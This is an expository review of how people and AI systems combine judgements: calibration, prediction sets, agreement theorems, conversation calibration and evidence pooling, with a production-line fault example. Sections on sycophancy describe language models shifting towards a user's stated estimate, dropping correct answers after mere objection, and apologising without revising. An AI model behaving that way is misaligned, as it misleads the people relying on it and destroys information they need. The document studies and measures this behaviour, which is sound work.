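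Corrections to a model's stated confidence often fail on a new topic. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a year of the truth. The probabilities averaged 34%, but only about 10% of the guesses were that close. On school-level science questions, nearly all the models were right more often than they predicted. A correction learned from the hard questions would have lowered their confidence on the easy ones, making it even less accurate.

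A new model version can also make the record out of date. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst Brier score in ConfidenceBench, 0.367, although it was newer than Google's 2.5 models, which did better. Results can also change when the model and questions stay the same. Fable 5 was right on 95% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, but on 89% when it had to search the full folder. The team should start a new record when the model, the kind of question or the way of asking changes. It should also keep a record of the engineer's percentages, since people are prone to overconfidence too.

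### Labelling the kind of uncertainty

An AI system could also report whether its uncertainty comes from chance (aleatoric) or from missing knowledge (epistemic). *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how such labels affect people's use of advice. In each, 80 US residents estimated house prices, saw a price range from a simulated AI system, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the middle of the range. Someone who went from $200,000 to $250,000 after seeing a range centred on $300,000 had moved halfway, which counted as giving the advice a weight of 0.5.

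In the first experiment, each person judged 12 houses. Half were told that the width of the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Both groups gave less weight to wider ranges, and the label made no significant difference. Weight seemed to fall faster with width under the "knowledge" label, but this could have been chance (p = 0.08).

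In the second experiment, each person judged 16 apartments. One group saw only the range, while the other also saw a rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight people gave the advice did not differ significantly between the groups (0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them). Within the second group, the weight fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, and people responded to the two kinds of uncertainty in much the same way. An exploratory analysis suggested that people were more likely to reject advice completely when they saw a high rating for either kind, but the evidence was borderline for epistemic uncertainty.

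Confusion about the terms is unlikely to explain these results, because participants had to pass a test on them first. A better explanation may be that the distinction had no practical use in this task, since participants couldn't look up a missing fact about a house and so had no reason to treat missing knowledge differently from chance. The researchers also did not measure whether the labels made estimates more accurate. For a team that can collect more evidence, naming the missing fact is likely to be more useful than a label such as "high epistemic uncertainty", because a statement like "I have no log entries after January" gives the engineer something to look for.

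### Prediction sets that both parties build

When a question has many possible answers, a short list can be more useful than a probability for each. A prediction set is a list built to contain the true answer with a stated frequency. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a way for a person and an AI system to build one together. The person proposes a list, and the AI system removes some answers and adds others. The method has two aims:

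- **Do not remove a right answer the person had.** When the person's list contains the truth, the final list may lose it in at most a chosen share of cases, such as 5%.
- **Add a right answer the person missed.** When the person's list does not contain the truth, the final list must include it in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 70%.

Within these limits, the final list should be as short as possible. Noorani and colleagues prove that the best method uses two cut-offs on the probability of each answer, one for answers the person listed and one for the rest. In practice, the team uses the AI system's probabilities in place of the true ones and sets the cut-offs from past cases with known answers. They set the first cut-off so that, in at least 95% of the past cases where the person's list included the true answer, the AI system gave that answer a probability at or above the cut-off.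 They set the second using the cases where the person's list missed the true answer.

Suppose the engineer on the production line lists a bearing fault and a fault in another part. The AI system assigns these probabilities of 45% and 2%. It assigns 44% to a misreading sensor on a healthy machine and 9% to a real vibration without a fault. If the cut-off is 5% for keeping an answer the engineer listed and 30% for adding a new one, the other part drops off the list and the misreading sensor joins it. The final list is "a bearing fault or a misreading sensor".

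The guarantee holds if new cases resemble past ones, no matter how the person makes the list or how good the AI system is. A weak system just produces longer lists. For cases that change over time, a second version of the method adjusts the cut-offs after each outcome and meets the targets in the long run. Both guarantees hold only on average, so the lost answers could still be concentrated in one rare kind of case.

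Noorani and colleagues tested the method on blurred photographs, medical diagnosis and crime rates. Only the photographs involved real human judgements, though each "human" list combined several people's answers. On the hardest photographs, lists of the two most common human answers contained the truth 80% of the time. The joint lists contained it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 answers. The AI system alone needed an average of 1.65 answers for about the same accuracy. Meeting the two targets would give this 90%: 95% of the 80% that people had right, plus 70% of the 20% they missed.

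In the diagnosis test, a rule-based program stood in for the doctor, and its lists of up to two diagnoses were right 87% of the time. The lists it made jointly with GPT-5 were right 93% of the time, as were those it made with the weaker GPT-4o. The GPT-5 lists were slightly shorter than the program's own, while the GPT-4o lists averaged 3.14 diagnoses.

A longer list that includes the right answer helps only if the person uses it well. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to conversations and tested it with 50 people, who each did 20 rounds of a counting task. Participants saw a crowded image for one second and gave three consecutive numbers as possible counts of, say, the triangles in it. They then saw the AI system's list, looked at the image again briefly, and revised their numbers.

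Under one setting of the method, people who started with the right number dropped it in 5% of cases when the AI system's lists kept it and in 35% when a list left it out. Under another setting, people who had missed the right number found it in 36% of cases when the AI system listed it and in 6% when it did not. Harder images may explain part of these gaps, because both the AI system and the person were more likely to get them wrong. But the researchers also randomly assigned people to stricter or looser targets. With the stricter targets, people abandoned fewer right answers and recovered more of the ones they had missed, which is better evidence that the lists themselves influenced people's answers.

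The guarantee covers the AI system's lists, not the person's final answer. Even when the right number was on the list, most people who had missed it did not choose it. Lists also add little to a yes-or-no question. If the question is whether the machine has a fault, the possible lists are "fault", "no fault" and both, and a list of both does not distinguish a 47% chance from a 57% chance.

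## Exchanging judgements and handling disagreement

When the engineer on the production line learns that the AI system puts the probability of a fault at 47%, that number is evidence for the engineer, because it partly reflects maintenance logs the engineer has not seen. The engineer's estimate of 57% is likewise evidence for the AI system. Both therefore have a reason to revise their estimates, and under certain conditions they must reach the same estimate.

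### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have a common prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen completely different evidence.

Two people have a common prior if, before seeing any evidence, they gave the same probability to every possible state of the world, including what evidence each of them would receive. Something is common knowledge between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If they tell each other their probabilities and trust each other, those probabilities become common knowledge.

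The proof starts from the set of all situations compatible with what the two people commonly know. If the first person's probability for the event is 57% in every one of these situations, the event's probability across the whole set is 57%. By the same reasoning, if the second person's probability is 47% in every one of them, the event's probability across the set is 47%. A single prior can't assign the event both probabilities across the same set.

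Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In Aumann's example, four cases are equally likely, and the event happens in cases 1 and 4. The first person can tell only whether the case is among the first two or the last two. The second can tell only whether it is case 4. In case 1, the first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. But the second person can't rule out case 3, in which the first would not know whether the second's number was 1/3 or 1. The numbers are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

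Someone who hears only a probability also can't tell how much evidence supports it, or how much weight to give it. Aumann imagines two people who each toss the same coin, knowing nothing about its bias. If one tosses it once and gets heads, and the other tosses it four times and gets three heads, both will put the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3.

The engineer and the AI system can do better if they know which information they share. The engineer's 57% corresponds to odds of 1.33. The 10% starting point and the vibration reading together give odds of 0.44. The AI system can divide 1.33 by 0.44 to work out that the engineer has other evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, even without knowing what that evidence is.

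Real parties seldom meet the theorem's conditions. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, and suggests that they may suspect each other of systematic errors. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, adds that people discard unwelcome evidence, interpret the same claim differently, argue for fun, or doubt each other's honesty. A further problem with a language model is that nobody can inspect its prior. The engineer and the AI system can agree on a 10% starting probability for a fault, but they cannot agree on the probability of everything the other might have observed.

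Aaronson also shows how much the theory differs from ordinary conversation. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If both meet Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but few people expect to have that much influence.

According to *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026), even if two people only come close to having common knowledge of their probabilities, there is a limit to how far apart those probabilities can be.

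### Exchanging probabilities in rounds

People can build common knowledge by taking turns announcing their probabilities. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that two people with a common prior and a finite number of possible observations will eventually agree if they keep announcing and updating. In the four-case example, the second person announces 1/3, which rules out case 4. If it were case 3, the first person would now be sure the event does not happen. The first person announces 1/2 instead, so the second can rule out case 3 and also moves to 1/2.

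The process can be slow, and progress may be invisible. Two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. They can also agree too early, before they have finished learning from each other. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which two people each state 1/4 twice and then both switch to 3/4. Every 1/4 after the first is informative because it rules out situations in which the speaker would have been certain by then.

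The same paper proves that two perfectly rational people could exchange any finite sequence of probabilities, unless one claims certainty and the other then disagrees. Judging whether two parties reasoned well therefore requires seeing their evidence, not just the probabilities they exchanged.

Aaronson worked out that two people need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. For a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 90% probability, that is on the order of 1,000 messages. Doing the calculations is much harder than exchanging the messages. Aaronson's method for imitating perfect reasoners takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion for the same targets. Aaronson accepts that this is not practical.

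### Conversation calibration

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect rationality with a condition that a team can check against outcomes. Their example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two follow these steps:

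1. Each looks at their own evidence.
2. The model states a probability.
3. The doctor replies with a probability. If the two numbers are within a chosen margin, ε, they stop.
4. Otherwise the model revises its number, and they continue taking turns until they are within the margin.
5. Both later learn the outcome and can use it to improve their replies in future cases.

Conversation calibration means that one party's predictions remain calibrated given what the other party said in the previous round. If the model is conversation-calibrated, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases in which the doctor said v′ and the model then predicted v. The same must hold for every pair of numbers and every round.

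Ordinary calibration is easier to achieve. Suppose an AI system's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time overall. They come true only 50% of the time when the engineer has just said 20%, and 90% of the time when the engineer has just said 80%. If the two situations are equally common, the AI system is well calibrated, but it isn't learning enough from what the engineer says.

If both parties are conversation-calibrated, every substantial disagreement makes the next statement more accurate. Suppose in 100 past cases the AI system stated 60% and the engineer replied 40%. Because the engineer is conversation-calibrated, 40 of the machines had a fault. The AI system's Brier score is 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.28, and the engineer's is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between the two numbers, and the same rule holds for any other pair.

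A disagreement of more than ε therefore lowers the Brier score by more than ε². While more than a share δ of cases remain unsettled, each round lowers the average score over all cases by at least ε²δ. The average can't fall below zero, so the disagreements have to end. Collina and colleagues prove that, given enough cases, the parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a share δ of cases. Their final numbers are also more accurate on average than either party's first ones. This limit on rounds matches Aaronson's bound but doesn't require a common prior or perfect reasoning.

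The condition applies to both parties. If only the AI system is conversation-calibrated, its replies still improve on the engineer's last statement on average, but the engineer's next reply can undo the gain.

Collina and colleagues also show how to make any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever the other party is. The guarantee requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, which is again a billion when both margins are 10%. That figure holds even if an adversary picks cases that are hard to predict, so ordinary work should need far fewer, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method with people. A small team can make a rougher check by sorting each party's numbers into low, middle and high. This gives nine combinations, so getting 100 cases in each takes at least 900.

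### How two parties can agree and still miss the answer

Two parties can agree and still know much less than they would if they pooled their evidence. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works like a pair of switches. Two people each see a different switch, which is equally likely to be up or down. A light is on if exactly one switch is up. Each person gives a 50% probability that the light is on, so they agree immediately. If they told each other the positions of their switches, they would know for certain whether it is on.

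Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such cases are rare, in the sense that almost any small change to the probabilities removes the problem. Suppose the second switch is up 51% of the time. The first person's probability is then 49% if the first switch is up and 51% if it is down. The second person can tell from that number whether the first switch is up, and so knows whether the light is on.

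This works only if the first person states the exact number. If they round to the nearest 5%, as language models often do, both 49% and 51% become 50%, and the information is lost. A rule that lets the parties stop when they are within 10 points of each other would also end this conversation at once. In practice, parties who exchange probabilities can miss evidence more often than the mathematical result suggests.

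*Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition under which exchanging probabilities works. Whenever the pooled evidence would allow a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one party's own evidence must also allow a slightly better one. The switches fail this condition because neither switch is informative alone. On the production line, the inspection and the logs are each evidence of a fault on their own, so exchanging probabilities is more likely to succeed. If evidence is informative only in combination, the parties have to exchange the evidence itself.

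The parties must also meet a stricter standard than conversation calibration. After every statement by one party, the other's reply must be at least as accurate as the best prediction rule, from a chosen class, that uses only the replying party's own evidence.

### Exchanging recommendations loses information

Many AI systems give a recommendation without a probability. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can hurt collaboration. In one example, Alice and Bob must answer a yes-or-no question that depends on three hidden signs, each equally likely to be plus or minus. Alice sees the first and third signs, and Bob sees the second.

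The probability that the answer is yes starts at 0.50. A plus as the first sign raises it by 0.20, and a minus lowers it by 0.20. The first two signs raise it by 0.15 if they match and lower it by 0.15 if they differ. An even number of minuses among the three signs raises it by 0.10, and an odd number lowers it by 0.10. If the signs are +, −, +, the probability given the full evidence is 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so "no" is the better answer.

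| Round | Speaker | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | Yes |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | Yes |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | Yes |

Alice doesn't know the second sign, so at first she can use only the 0.20. When Bob hears 0.70, he knows that the first sign is a plus. He sees a minus and replies with 0.55. He would have said 0.85 if he had seen a plus, so Alice can now infer the second sign and combine it with the third.

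If they exchange only recommendations, Bob says "yes" whether his estimate is 0.55 or 0.85, so Alice learns nothing about the second sign and repeats her first answer. They agree from the start, and more rounds would not help.

Across all combinations of signs, this first answer differs a quarter of the time from the one that the full evidence supports. In those cases the evidence favours the other answer by only 55% to 45%, so the loss in accuracy is small. Alice and Bob would be right 72.5% of the time if they exchanged probabilities and 70% if they exchanged recommendations.

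Shi and colleagues then tested pairs of AI agents on mazes of 36 squares. Each agent saw a map with half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents took turns for four rounds before choosing each move. The researchers tried this with four OpenAI language models: GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and the older GPT-4.1-mini.

For three of the models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves, and sometimes worse. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with probabilities. The researchers then used 100 other mazes to train a small program that corrected each stated probability, using what the other agent had said in the previous round. After four rounds, the share of mazes each model solved was at least twice as high with corrected probabilities as with uncorrected ones.

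Some of this improvement had little to do with communication. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, so the program could help just by steering the agents away from the other two directions. With GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that did only this worked about as well as the program. With GPT-5, the program did slightly better than the rule, which is some evidence that the correction made the exchange itself more informative. The test covered only 30 mazes and involved no people.

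Sending more text made the results worse. Two of the models solved almost no mazes when they received the other agent's full response, including its reasoning where available, even though GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. This is a reason to exchange a short list of evidence with a corrected probability rather than one party's full reasoning.

### How sycophancy destroys information

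Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with people whatever the evidence. Shi and colleagues describe one form of it as a pull towards the other party's last statement. If p is the probability that the speaker's evidence supports, and q is what the other party just said, the speaker reports

1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(q − 1/2).

An honest report has c = 1 and λ = 0. If c is above 1, the report is overconfident, and λ sets how strongly the report is pulled towards q.

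In the example with the three signs, Alice has just said 0.70. Bob should reply with 0.55 if the second sign is a minus and 0.85 if it is a plus, but suppose he shifts his answer partway back toward hers.

| How far Bob moves towards Alice's 0.70 | Report if the second sign is a minus | Report if the second sign is a plus |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Half of the way | 0.625 | 0.775 |
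| Nine-tenths of the way | 0.685 | 0.715 |
| All of the way | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If Alice knows that Bob moves half of the way toward her estimate, she can work out what his evidence was. If he moves nine-tenths of the way, she can still do so in theory, but not if he rounds to the nearest 5%, because he then reports 0.70 whatever he saw. If he moves all of the way, his report is the same whatever he saw even without rounding, so she cannot recover his evidence. Alice stays with "yes" and may feel more confident because Bob agrees.

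Shi and colleagues tested the partial kind of distortion on small neural networks they had trained to solve the mazes. Without distortion, the networks solved more mazes with each round of conversation. When the researchers made the reports both overconfident and sycophantic, performance fell sharply. A correction that used both the report and the other party's previous statement restored performance almost completely.

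An AI system can pass a check for conversation calibration by repeating the engineer's estimates. If the engineer is well calibrated, 70% of the cases to which both assign a 70% probability will prove true. *Collaborative Prediction* sets a stricter standard, which the AI system fails if it has useful evidence of its own, because repeating the engineer's estimates ignores that evidence.

A team can check whether an AI system is deferring too much to an engineer by comparing the judgement it recorded privately with the one it gives after hearing the engineer's estimate. A change may be justified, since the estimate may reflect evidence that the AI system lacks. But once the AI system has the engineer's full evidence record, the estimate should have much less effect. The team can test this by giving the AI system the same record in two fresh sessions, saying in one that the engineer puts the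 probability at 20% and in the other at 80%. If the two replies differ widely over several trials, the system is following the engineer more than the evidence.

### How AI models respond when users disagree

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 language models respond when a user objects to an answer. They wrote 210 questions asking for facts, explanations or advice and put them to each model. A simulated user then objected to the answers, with phrases ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Another language model classified the 32,340 replies, and the researchers compared a sample of its labels with human ones.

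| What the model did with its original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Kept it | 65.0% |
| Softened or modified it | 18.4% |
| Abandoned it | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with another claim | 1.5% |

The models were much more accommodating in tone than in substance. They apologised, praised the user or otherwise validated the objection in 85% of replies, and openly resisted it in 2%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim. So "You're right, I apologise" is weak evidence that a model has revised its claim. The engineer should ask for a new probability and compare it with the old one.

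The simulated users objected whether or not the answer was right, and gave no evidence. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that changed one was usually abandoning a correct answer. Softening advice can be more reasonable, so the study doesn't show how many of the changes were mistakes. It also did not test whether models change their answers when a user presents good evidence.

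GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. More capable models were not consistently firmer. Models referred the user to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice, but in only 6% of replies about facts.

The finer distinctions are less reliable than the broad ones. Two human annotators agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 69% of replies, mostly disagreeing over whether a model had kept or softened it. The conversations also ended after one objection, whereas earlier studies that Alnasser and colleagues review found that accuracy falls when users keep pressing. Those studies also found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a simple "are you sure?"

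### What developers ask of their models

Two major developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company also uses in training. Infinity Compliance's *Anthropic is training Claude to disagree, and that may be its trump card* quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks the model to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to" and to point out things people may not want to hear. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists standards of honesty that include being truthful, calibrated and non-manipulative.

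OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February 2025 version, under which the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything" and may politely push back. That sentence is about requests that conflict with established principles or the user's interests, so it applies only indirectly to disputes over facts. The Model Spec also covers honesty and factuality, according to Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), which presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec.

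Calibration is the most useful of these standards for joint work. A calibrated model should barely change its probability when a user only repeats an objection, but should change it substantially when the user supplies strong new evidence. Published rules describe what a developer intends, though, and Alnasser's results show how much models vary in practice. The rules also apply only to the AI system, so the engineer must follow the same standard when working with it and explain any change of mind by pointing to evidence.

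### Settling a disagreement

The engineer and the AI system can handle a disagreement in five steps:

1. Check that both are answering the same question, using the agreed definition of a fault.
2. Exchange evidence records. Each party then gives its own likelihood ratio for every item, including those it had not seen before.
3. Compare the ratios and find the item on which they differ most.
4. Test that item, if the result could change the decision.
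5. If no test is possible in time, or two rounds pass without new evidence, record the disagreement and stop.

The third step is simple arithmetic when the items are independent. The engineer's odds divided by the AI system's odds equal the product of the factors by which they differ on each line. Suppose that, after reading each other's records, the two disagree about the metal flakes in the grease. The engineer gives the flakes a ratio of 3, while the AI system gives them a ratio of 1 because it has found reports of similar flakes in sound machines. They also differ slightly about the logs.

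| | Engineer | AI system | Engineer's figure divided by AI system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Vibration reading | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Metal flakes | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Maintenance logs | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| **Final odds** | **2** | **0.89** | **2.25** |
| **Probability of a fault** | **67%** | **47%** | |

The flakes account for most of the disagreement, and the logs slightly reduce it. This comparison is useful even when two parties agree, because two large differences can cancel out and leave the same final number.

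A laboratory can test whether the flakes are bearing steel. Before sending the sample, both parties write down what each result would mean, so that neither can explain the result away. If they agree on a ratio of 3 for bearing steel and 1 for anything else, a positive result raises the AI system's ratio to the engineer's, and a negative result lowers the engineer's probability to 40%. Either result reduces the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to 6 or 7. The remaining gap comes from the logs.

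If the laboratory needs two days and the decision is due in an hour, arguing further about the flakes is unlikely to help. The engineer and the AI system should record both probabilities, the point they disagree on and the test that would settle it. They should not record a compromise in place of the two numbers, so that they can score each estimate when the maintenance team eventually opens the machine.

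## Combining judgements without counting evidence twice

Suppose the engineer and the AI system resolve their disagreement about the metal flakes and both accept the likelihood ratios in the original record: 4 for the vibration reading, 3 for the inspection and 2 for the maintenance logs. Before they compared records, the engineer put the probability of a fault at 57% and the AI system put it at 47%, and they now need to agree on a single probability.

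### Three answers from the same evidence

Both parties started from odds of 1 to 9. They could combine their judgements in three ways.

| Method | Calculation | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | (57% + 47%) / 2 | 52% |
| Multiply each party's full evidence | 1/9 × (4 × 3) × (4 × 2) = 10.67 | 91% |
| Use each item once | 1/9 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 2.67 | 73% |

Using each item once gives the right answer, because the three items are independent given the machine's true state. The average is too low because it always lies between the two probabilities. Each party has evidence of a fault that the other lacks, so someone with all the evidence would be more confident than either. Multiplying the full evidence gives too high a figure because it counts the vibration reading twice, as if two separate sensors had produced it.

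Both mistakes make the estimate less accurate. If 73% of machines with this evidence are faulty, reporting 73% gives an expected Brier score of 0.20. Reporting 91% raises it to 0.23, and reporting 52% raises it to 0.24.

The parties can also reach 73% without listing their private items, provided they know which evidence they share. The engineer's odds and the AI system's odds both include their shared odds of 0.44 (the starting odds updated on the vibration reading), so multiplying the two counts the shared odds twice. Dividing by the shared odds corrects this and gives 1.33 × 0.89 / 0.44 = 2.67.

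Different items of evidence can also carry some of the same information. Suppose heavy loads cause both vibration and metal flakes in sound machines. Flakes might then be three times as probable in faulty machines as in sound ones overall, but only twice as probable among vibrating machines. The calculation already includes the vibration reading, so the right ratio for the flakes is 2, and the joint probability falls to 64%.

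### A model of overlap and trust

Few people work from a complete record. The model by Kong and colleagues describes what happens when someone combines her own judgement with an AI system's and misjudges how much evidence they share. It treats evidence as a set of cues, which are separate pieces of information about a yes-or-no question. The worker holds some cues, the AI system holds others, and each adds up the log-odds from its own. The model has four main quantities:

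- **Capability** is the total strength of the evidence a party tends to have. It determines how often that party is right alone.
- **Overlap** (λ) is the share of the AI system's cues that the worker already holds. On the production line the AI system has two items and the engineer already has one of them, so the overlap is 0.5.
- **Awareness** is how much of the overlap she recognises, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). At 0 she shows complete correlation neglect, which means that she treats overlapping evidence as independent.
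- **Trust weight** (β) is the factor by which she multiplies the AI system's evidence after allowing for the overlap she recognises. A weight of 1 means no discount.

If she recognises all of the overlap and has a trust weight of 1, she combines the two judgements as accurately as possible. When both parties are equally capable, she does this by multiplying each party's log-odds by 1/(1 + λ) and adding the results. This gives the sum of the two log-odds when there is no overlap and their average when the overlap is complete.

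A worker who ignores the overlap between her evidence and an AI system's always adds the system's report to her own evidence, and so counts the shared part twice. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound. A vibration reading is 4 times as likely if the machine is faulty as if it is sound, and the result of her own inspection is 1/5 as likely. The odds of a fault are 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, so she should lean towards "no fault". If an AI system that has seen only the vibration reading then reports an 80% probability of a fault, the report gives her no new evidence. But if she treats it as new, her odds become 4 × 4 × 1/5 = 3.2, and she wrongly switches to "fault" because the reading, counted twice, outweighs her inspection.

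For this kind of worker, Kong and colleagues divide the possible combinations of AI capability and overlap into three regions. In the "complementarity" region the team is most accurate, in the "impairment" region the person alone is, and in the "automation" region the AI system alone is. Impairment is possible only when λ is above 1 − β/2. The AI system then lowers the person's accuracy if its capability is less than (β + 2λ − 2)/β times the person's.

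The table applies their formulas to a worker who is right 76% of the time alone.

| Trust weight | Overlap above which a weak AI system can harm her accuracy | At overlap 0.9, it does so if its own accuracy is below | At overlap 0.5, it beats the team if its own accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 74.5% | 82.3% |

A more capable AI system can lower the team's accuracy because it gives the person more evidence to count twice. At an overlap of 0.9 and a trust weight of 1, an AI system with no information leaves her accuracy at 76.0%. One that is right 65% of the time lowers it to 75.1%, since nearly all its evidence repeats hers. As the AI system improves further, its new evidence begins to outweigh the double counting, and the team becomes more accurate than she is alone once the AI system is right more than 73.6%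 of the time.

Trusting the AI system a little too little protects her because it gives less weight to the shared evidence when she counts it a second time. With a trust weight of 0.5, she reaches 75.8% accuracy with the same 65%-accurate system. But when the AI system is strong, she makes too little use of good evidence, and as the system improves, it overtakes the team sooner on its own.

These losses are small. By the model's formulas, a worker with a trust weight of 1 loses at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. Counting an item twice usually strengthens a conclusion she would have reached anyway, so it distorts her probability much more than her yes-or-no answer. On the production line, the mistake raises the probability from 73% to 91%, which matters if the decision depends on how sure the two parties are.

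### What the ChatBench data show

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, the multiple-choice study in which AI help raised accuracy by 21 points. They based their estimates on 2,199 answers from 315 of its 643 participants. These 315 had answered alone before seeing a definite recommendation. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
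| Person with AI system | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated overlap | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Change in team accuracy under a simulated rule | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

The estimated trust weight was 0.285, with a 95% interval of 0.246 to 0.322. When the person and the AI system disagreed, the simulated rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI system's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, while people had followed GPT-4o in 70%. With Llama, the rule did worse than people. Kong and colleagues suggest that people could read Llama's reasoning and reject some of its bad answers, which the rule could not do.

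ChatBench mainly shows people giving new information too little weight, rather than double counting shared information. In the model, at a trust weight of 0.285, an AI system can lower a person's accuracy only if the overlap exceeds 0.86, far above either estimate. The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, though they do not show how much of the overlap people recognised. In *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), Zewe presents the danger of an AI system repeating what people already know as a key finding, but that danger comes from the theory.

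The low trust weight should also be interpreted cautiously, because some of the apparent undertrust may come from participants' lack of information. The researchers measured the AI system's evidence by its accuracy over as many as 50 attempts at the same question, but participants saw only the response it gave them, so they had no direct way of knowing how reliable it was on that question.

Overlap varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning. A larger AI system will not necessarily have less overlap with a person. If it draws more cues at random from the same pool, its expected overlap stays equal to the share of the pool that the person already holds. To reduce it, developers would have to train the system to supply the cues people tend to miss.

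### Rules for pooling finished judgements

When nobody has listed the evidence, the team has to combine the finished judgements. The easiest rule is to average the probabilities. Log-odds pooling averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose three models put the probability of a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. The simple average is 35%, while log-odds pooling gives 31%. The gap widens when one probability is extreme. For 1% and 50%, the simple average is 25.5% and log-odds pooling gives 9%. A party that says "1%" too readily can therefore dominate the pool, so the team should first use each party's track record to correct its figures.

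Both rules give 52% on the production line because both take an average. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that averaging suits parties whose evidence mostly overlaps, while parties with separate evidence should do something closer to adding. A common remedy is to extremise the pooled forecast, which means moving it further from the middle. The less the evidence overlaps, the further the forecast should move. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) adds that heavily shared evidence sometimes calls for moving the forecast towards the middle instead, and that the calculation should include the probability before anyone saw evidence.

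That starting probability makes a large difference here. Because both parties began at 10%, 52% already reflects strong evidence, yet pushing it away from 50% barely changes it. The engineer's evidence has a combined ratio of 12, or 2.48 in log-odds, and the AI system's has a ratio of 8, or 2.08. Each party holds two items and they share one, so Kong and colleagues' rule for equally capable parties gives each a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. The weighted sum is 3.04. Adding the starting log-odds of −2.20 gives 0.84, a probability of 70%. The rule is an approximation because it assumes that items are typically of similar strength, but its result is close to the 73% that a full record supports.

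A team can learn the weights from past cases. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each party's answer becomes a number, positive for one option and negative for the other, and its size is the party's confidence. The method finds the weights that best predict the right answers in past cases, then adds up the weighted judgements in a new case. If two parties tend to repeat each other, their weights shrink, so the method adjusts for average overlap without anyone measuring it. It cannot detect when the overlap is unusually large in a particular case.

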